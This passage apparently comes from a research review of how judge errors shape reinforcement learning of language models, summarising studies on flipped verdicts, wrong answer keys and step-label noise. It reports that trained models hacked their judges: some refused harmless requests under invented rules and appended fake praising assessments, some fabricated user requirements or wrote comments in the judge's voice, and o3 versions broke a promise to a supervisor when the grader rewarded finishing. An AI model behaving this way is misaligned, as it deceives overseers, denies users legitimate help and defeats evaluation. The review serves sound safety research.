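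The last column is J/σ, and it shows that kappa has some relevance to training. When nearly all traces are correct, much of the variation in reward comes from the judge's false rejections, and dividing by σ weakens the signal. J gives the direction of learning, but the speed of learning also depends on the mix of traces. Kappa is a reasonable guide to that speed if the developer measures it on the traces the target model is currently writing.

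Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order. In one of their examples, two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which contain one. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the other responses, while judge B finds 57% and wrongly flags 8%. Judge A has the higher J (0.61 to 0.49), but judge B has the higher kappa (0.42 to 0.38, calculated from the published counts).

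Collot and colleagues wanted to compare models, not train them. Judge A is better for this because the measured difference between two models' violation rates is J times the true difference, and A has the higher J. For training with GRPO, the two judges would provide almost the same signal on this mix, because A's many false alarms also raise σ.

### Training with randomly flipped verdicts

Rad's team tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. The researchers checked its solutions with unit tests and flipped the results at random to produce chosen error rates. They trained the model five times with each setting, then measured how many of 594 other problems it solved on the first attempt.

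| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results follow the predicted order. The judge with a J of 0.7 has the error rates from the example above, and training with it gained 5.8 points, compared with 8 points for training with perfect verdicts. The collapse at a J of −0.1 may be partly an artefact, because responses over the length limit automatically earned nothing, which lowered the real J further. The runs were too short to show whether training with errors would eventually have caught up with training on perfect verdicts.

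At a J of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones, probably because most programs were wrong at the start, so a lenient judge gave many undeserved rewards. If every problem were equally hard, the average advantage gap in groups of eight would start at about 0.60 with the lenient judge and 0.75 with the strict one. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that rejecting correct programs does more harm late in training, when most traces are correct and false rejections cause most of the noise, but none of these runs came close to that stage.

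Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used short Python problems with three unit tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. They flipped every test result for all 16 responses to a problem at a chosen rate. The false positive and false negative rates both equalled this flip rate, so J was 1 minus twice the flip rate.

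| Flip rate | J | Best score | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.900 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | −0.4 (−2.0 to +1.2) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.4) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | −30.1 (−48.1 to −12.2) |

The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, with a response that contains no code block scoring −0.25. Each figure is the highest score a run reached during training, averaged over three to six runs. Using the highest scores raises the figures for every setting and hides later declines, but scores at two fixed points late in training show a similar pattern, falling by less than one point at flip rates up to 20% and by about two points at 30%.

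The model scored 0.487 before training, so it improved even at a flip rate of 50%, where J was zero. It could still improve because the researchers never flipped the −0.25 penalty for responses without code. At that flip rate, a response with code earned 0.5 on average whether or not the code worked, so the model could learn to finish its response and include a program, which many early responses failed to do. The published records aren't enough to determine how much of the gain came from this and how much from better programs.

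Flipping a whole group is also an unusually mild kind of error. It exactly reverses the advantages, so training moves in the wrong direction on that problem, but at a flip rate of 20% there are four updates in the right direction for each one in the wrong direction. Flipping the verdict on each response separately scrambles the order within a group. At a rate of 10%, this lowered the best score to 0.864, and flipping each test result separately lowered it to 0.854, although each figure comes from only two runs. A judge that reads traces one at a time probably makes errors somewhere between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on traces for the same problem, though some of this may reflect how hard the problem was.

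Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The target model reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They did only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in more than their error rates, but 0.704 is far lower than any result with random flips at rates up to 40%.

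### Training on wrong answer keys

Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model trained entirely on wrong answers scored within five points of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the data and found that many of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format.

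To remove correct answers that had been mislabelled as wrong, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem. They compared the supposedly wrong answers with this list, using a symbolic checker and then a GPT-5 judge, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on either these wrong answers or clean labels.

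Training on the wrong answers lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC problems, compared with clean labels. The average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 with 100%. With 50% wrong answers, five modified versions of GRPO still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean labels.

A wrong key is worse than a randomly flipped verdict because it reverses the reward for the same problem every time. Suppose the key for the bakery problem gives 16 bags instead of 11. The checker rejects every correct trace and accepts every trace that miscalculates 60 − 38 as 32 and then divides correctly. If 40% of wrong traces do this, the false positive rate is 40%, the false negative rate is 100%, and J for this problem is −0.40.

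Zhu and Kang's model, trained only on wrong answer keys, did slightly better than the starting model when each had one attempt at a problem, although by the logic above it should have collapsed. It had probably learned to present its answers properly, since a reward for putting any answer in a box worked at least as well. When each had several attempts, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the starting model.

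The wrong answers had come from the same model before training, so it could easily reproduce them. When trained on them, it received 149% more reward on average than with clean labels, and its choices became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make. A proxy that shares the target model's misconceptions could have the same effect.

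They also tested how human labelling mistakes affect models that turn questions into database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 training examples from a widely used dataset. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is the most realistic of these experiments because nobody added the errors on purpose, but the errors came from human annotators, so it shows that human labels can also make a trained model less accurate.

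### Errors in step labels

Most of this theory concerns labels that give one verdict for a whole trace. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied step labels by randomly flipping some of the human labels in PRM800K. They varied the share of traces affected and the chance of flipping each step, then tested how well reward models trained on the altered labels could tell right from wrong solutions to grade-school problems.

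A conventional process reward model was highly sensitive to labelling errors. A generative one, which writes out a check before giving its verdict, was less sensitive, possibly because the researchers trained it only on written checks whose verdicts matched the labels. A competent model's verdict will seldom match a flipped label, so this filter may have removed many of the mislabelled examples.

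Step labels are fragile partly because training ignores the steps after the first one marked wrong. If a correct second step in a ten-step trace is marked wrong, the reward model learns nothing from the remaining eight. Errors also accumulate when the trained reward model scores a trace. Suppose a trace passes only if every step passes, and the model wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps at random. It will then accept about 81% of correct four-step traces, 60% of ten-step ones and 21% of thirty-step ones.

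This experiment measured the reward model's accuracy, not the target model's. Another part of the study comes closer to measuring the target model's accuracy by using reward models to pick the best of several answers. In mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, conventional process reward models picked better answers than conventional outcome reward models. They had no such advantage across 14 subjects, including law and health, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had labelled the steps. Errors in the Llama model's labels may be responsible, but the reasoning traces were also longer. When Lee and colleagues had a stronger model refine the labels for the generative process reward model, its results didn't improve.

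### Random and consistent errors

Random errors partly average out because the target model learns from many similar traces. If it makes the subtraction error from the bakery example in 1,000 traces and subtracts correctly in another 1,000, the example judge accepts about 200 of the traces with the error and 900 of those without it. The reward therefore still favours correct subtraction. The errors don't average out fully because training ends after a limited number of steps, and they make each step less reliable.

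Now suppose the judge accepts every trace with a subtraction slip but catches all other mistakes. If a fifth of the wrong traces contain such a slip, its overall false positive rate is still 20% and its J is still 0.70. But on problems where subtraction slips are the only mistakes, the false positive rate is 100% and J is −0.10, so training on those problems makes the slip more likely.

The distinction between random and consistent errors explains most of the disagreement between the experiments. Plesner's team drew new random flips each time a problem came up, whereas Zhu and Kang's wrong answers stayed the same throughout. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate. They argue that random errors mostly slow learning, while consistent errors gradually reduce accuracy, or can make it collapse if the target model learns to exploit them.

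The evidence suggests that judges' errors are largely consistent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. In another, nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones. Gupta and Joshi also report a comparison in which training with judges at most 81% accurate made the target model worse, while training with judges at least 92% accurate improved it. On an even mix of correct and wrong responses, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, and random errors at that rate should have slowed learning without reversing it.

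Developers can correct for random errors if they know the true and false positive rates. Subtracting the false positive rate from each reward and dividing by J, the difference between the two rates, gives correct traces an expected reward of 1 and wrong traces 0. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, so it has to be applied afterwards. It also magnifies the noise when J is small. Consistent errors are harder to correct, because one pair of rates doesn't describe them. When Zhu and Kang tried a related method on their wrong answers, it did no better than ordinary GRPO, even though they gave it the true error rates.

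Even random errors can be harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by only about four points, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4. In another experiment, which penalised moving away from the starting model, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the small losses may reflect Qwen more than training in general.

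Some Qwen results are also hard to interpret because the model can improve even when the rewards are random. Completely random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on newer problems, and researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test during its original training, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text. Zhu and Kang used the same model and test, but they also found losses on test sets that included problems published after the model's release.

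A developer can look for consistent errors by calculating J separately for each type of mistake and level of difficulty, using traces with carefully checked labels. This can take relatively few labels. If a judge accepts 10 out of 50 traces with a subtraction slip, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate on such slips runs from about 11% to 33%. That range is too wide to compare two good judges, but it rules out the possibility that this judge nearly always misses the slip.

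## Does agreement measured beforehand hold up during training?

Developers usually measure a judge's kappa or error rates on traces collected before training. Training then shifts the target model towards whatever scores highly, including wrong traces that the judge overrates. The judge's mistakes can therefore become much more common even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

Suppose 10 of every 100 wrong traces end with the words "I have checked the arithmetic". The judge accepts 9 of those 10 but only 10 of the other 90, so its false positive rate is 19%. Training makes the line more common, until 90 of every 100 wrong traces end with it. The judge now accepts 81 of those and about 1 of the other 10, so its false positive rate rises to 82%. If it accepts 90% of correct traces throughout, J falls from 0.71 to 0.08, and the reward carries almost no information about correctness. The theory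 that links J to the speed of learning assumes fixed error rates, so it can't predict this kind of reward hacking.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

To find out whether agreement predicts a judge's value in training, researchers need a rater who can score both the judges' training examples and the finished models. People are too slow for that. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, therefore used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in place of the human. The experiment went as follows:

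1. gpt-oss-120b scores about 164,000 responses to general chat prompts from 0 to 9, reasoning in writing before each score.
2. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores. Some of these judges give a score immediately. Others learn to reason first, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then training with reinforcement learning to get closer to its scores.
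3. They measure each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 other examples, using Krippendorff's alpha.
4. They train three target models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using a judge's scores as the reward.
5. gpt-oss-120b scores the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Fine-tuning raised the alpha of the 14-billion-parameter judge from 0.42 to 0.88. The fine-tuned judges had similar alphas, but the models they trained were very different.

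| Judge | Alpha with gpt-oss-120b | Target models, as scored by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 0.860 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | high scores, still rising late in training |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.893 | high scores, still rising late in training |

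The judges with alphas of 0.860 and 0.859 agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, but only the smaller one trained models that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. The judge with the highest alpha used rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b but didn't reason, and it also led to reward hacking.

Most models trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the top score of 9 from those judges, while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Larger judges delayed the decline in gpt-oss-120b's ratings and let them peak higher, but none prevented it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

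Alpha was more informative among judges that reasoned in the same way. When Liu and colleagues shortened the 8-billion-parameter judge's reasoning from about 980 tokens to 200 and then 43, alpha fell from 0.893 to 0.860 and then 0.799, and the target models got worse too.

The good scores in the table were misleading. Liu and colleagues also tested some models on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, scored 39.1% on hard prompts and 89.6% on creative writing, where OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4%. Another copy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on hard prompts and 90.8% on creative writing, about level with o3 on both.

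These models had learned to deceive judges. The first refused harmless requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and then added what looked like a separate assessment praising the refusal. When a user asked for 350 words about good habits, gpt-oss-120b scored such a refusal 9 out of 9. The judge's instructions already warned against such tricks, and more specific warnings didn't help. The model trained on pairs did answer the question, but it also made up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

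One likely reason is that the reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, including its weaknesses, so bad responses that scored well with the judges also scored well with gpt-oss-120b. That would explain why judges that learned to reason without imitating it didn't produce the same result. A proxy trained to imitate people might similarly teach a target model to exploit weaknesses in people's judgment. People would be harder to fool with a needless refusal, though they have approved wrong answers from models trained in other ways. The experiment used general requests with no answer key, so it doesn't show how often the same problem occurs with reasoning traces.

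### Hacking a judge of mathematics

In mathematics, researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers throughout training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did this for twelve combinations of target model and judge. The target models were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, working on grade-school problems. The judge read the problem and the solution without a reference answer, and the reward was based on how likely the judge was to say "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

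| Judge | 0.5B model: answers accepted, before and after | 0.5B model: accuracy after (0.33 before) | 1.5B model: answers accepted, before and after | 1.5B model: accuracy after (0.61 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | – | – | – | 0.47 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.59 |
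| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | – | – |
| None (answer key as reward) | – | 0.32 | – | 0.65 |

"After" means after 150 training steps, and all figures come from 200 problems not used in training. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a growing share of the smaller model's answers, from 0.57 to 0.91, while that model's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. No combination raised average accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

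The smaller model's failure to improve may not be due to the judges, because training on the answer key didn't measurably help it either. But most of the judges made the model much worse, which the answer key didn't. For the larger model, the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points on a bigger test, so that model's failure to improve does reflect a problem with the judges.

These accuracies are for greedy answers, which a model produces by always choosing its most probable next token. Accuracy on the randomly sampled traces used in training rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang checked four of them and found that the models had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers they already gave most often, so a developer could easily mistake the rise for progress.

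The accepted errors were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one trace, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most reliable of the eight judges, accepted this error.

Measuring the judges beforehand was still useful. For each combination, Wang calculated the chance that the judge would score a random correct trace from before training above a random wrong one. The higher this figure, the less the judge was eventually fooled (rank correlation −0.69, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). But the early measurements were a poor guide to later error rates. With a fixed cut-off for acceptance, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first accepted 80% of the smaller model's correct traces and 27% of its wrong ones, so J was about 0.54. Late in training it accepted 86% of the wrong ones, so J could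 be no higher than 0.14. Even the best judge's false positive rate for this model rose from 16% to 47%.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline with far more capable models. Their target model was similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Flash Lite. At regular points in training, they measured how well the judge's verdicts agreed with the true answers to hard contest problems. Agreement fell steadily as the reward rose, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The target model had learned to write comments in the judge's voice, and did so in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training.

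### What predicts a useful judge better

A benchmark of fixed outputs should be a better guide when the target model also stays fixed, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found this in *RewardBench 2*. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-16 sampling.

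The benchmark was a much weaker predictor of results in reinforcement learning. The team used 17 of the reward models to train a target model with proximal policy optimization, a forerunner of GRPO. Very low benchmark scores did predict poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good target models.

Whether the reward model and the target model had the same starting point mattered more. When they didn't, results dropped sharply, even if the reward model had one of the highest benchmark scores. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct trained the target model, Tulu 3, badly, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in training. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own model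 instead of using that reward model directly.

This advice conflicts with the usual reason for choosing a judge from another company, which is that it is less likely to make the same errors as the target model. Both concerns may be justified, because a related reward model may score the target model's style of writing more reliably and still miss the errors they share. The experiment used trained reward models and measured results on a broad set of tasks, so it provides little evidence on whether a prompted judge should be related to the model whose reasoning it checks.

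Another useful sign is how often a judge gives different responses equal scores, because ties leave GRPO with less to learn from. If a judge answers yes or no to four equally weighted criteria, only five total scores are possible, so a group of eight responses must contain ties. If it rates each criterion from 0 to 10, 41 totals are possible.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on open-ended questions about medicine and science. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings and led to the better target model in 10 of 16 comparisons, though chance alone would produce a result at least that good more than a fifth of the time. The result was clearer with the stronger of the two judges, gpt-oss-20b, for which ratings led to the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Yet ratings made this judge less accurate in all four settings,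 measured against a majority vote of three larger models. A less accurate judge may train a better model if it separates responses that would otherwise tie, much as the 1.7-billion-parameter probe trained a better model than larger probes did.

In the same study, judges assessed all the criteria in a single call to save money. This increased ties in seven of eight settings, and the resulting target model was better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. But using a single call also usually made the verdicts less accurate, so the ties may not explain this result. A model also graded all the trained models, as in much of this research.

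A judge that gives probabilities can also be checked for calibration. If a well-calibrated judge gives each of 100 traces an 80% chance of being correct, about 80 of them will be. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) checked calibration on the target model's own traces during training. They were promoting a judge made by their employer, FuturixAI, and compared it with an ordinary judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first calibrated both judges on labelled answers from other models. Neither judge saw reference answers.

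On average, the company's judge was off by 7.4 percentage points and the ordinary judge by 14.1. The target model, with 1.7 billion parameters, solved 72.2% of a set of competition problems before training. It solved 76.8% after training with the company's judge, 75.5% with the ordinary judge and 76.9% with the answer key. Random rewards raised the score only to 72.8%.

Neither judge showed signs of reward hacking over 100 steps, so a judge without reference answers can sometimes train a model as well as an answer key can. The evidence that calibration itself helps is weaker, because the 1.3-point difference between the judges could easily be chance, and each was used in only one training run. GRPO is also unaffected when a judge scores every trace too low by the same amount. The better-calibrated judge was also better at ranking correct traces above wrong ones for the same problem, which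 may have mattered more than its calibration.

Calibration can also break down when the problems change. In a separate run on problems that the target model mostly failed, the company's judge put the average chance that a trace was correct at 28%, but only 17% of traces were correct.

### Target models that side with the grader

Beyond learning the quirks of one judge, a target model could learn to work out what any grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developer intends.

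The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

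| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The team also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. This increase was clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others. When two authorities other than the grader disagreed, behaviour changed comparatively little.

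The invented documents described an automatic code grader, so the study doesn't directly show how models respond to a proxy that reads their reasoning. But it suggests another way for agreement measured beforehand to mislead. A developer typically tests a judge on outputs where the judge and people mostly agree. A reward-seeking model will behave well in those cases and look for ones where the judge and people disagree.

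### Fresh checks, stronger judges and early stopping

The most direct remedy is to have people label new traces during training, but none of these studies tested this. Agnihotri and Kapoor come closest, proposing to recalibrate their judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They tested the idea on fixed data rather than during training, and a hundred new labels reduced the judge's average calibration error on programming answers from 14.2 to 9.0 percentage points.

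A small number of labels would be enough to notice a collapse. Suppose people checked 50 wrong traces before training and 50 late in training. With a change like the one in Wang's experiment, the judge would accept about 13 of the first set and 43 of the second, a rise far too large to be chance. The checks would have to start early, because the judge took between about 13 and 49 steps, depending on the combination, to start accepting 30% of the kinds of wrong answers it would originally have rejected. The people would also need reference solutions and enough time, or a persuasive target model could mislead them too.

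A stronger judge helps, though it may only delay the problem. Within each model family that Wang tested, the larger judge was fooled less, but among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen model was much harder to fool than the OLMo one. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning, and the target model hacked it sooner. The judge's own ability seems to matter more than its lead over the target model. In a comparison that Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 2.6 times sooner because it was the weaker judge. Twelve combinations are too few to settle the question.

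Developers can also help the judge by adding a critic. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the target model took turns as the critic, arguing against a solution and receiving a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key, and stayed near its peak instead of falling.

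In early trials, the critic won almost every argument by writing at length, so the researchers limited its word count. When they paired it with the weakened judge, it often made up quotations from the solution it was criticising. Training with a critic also took more steps to reach the peak.

Ending training before accuracy declined, known as early stopping, would have avoided much of the damage in the runs without a critic. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall. Stopping at the first sign of hacking would have been too early in 33 of Wang's 42 runs, because the target model's accuracy on its training samples had not yet peaked.

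Testing the target model on problems with known answers would show when its accuracy peaks, but detecting a two-point drop could take about 2,000 problems, even if the two versions being compared differ on only a tenth of them. Kenton and colleagues point out that anyone who has the answers could use them as the reward. Without that many answers, it is more practical to keep checking the judge on small samples of new traces and stop training when its false positive rate rises.
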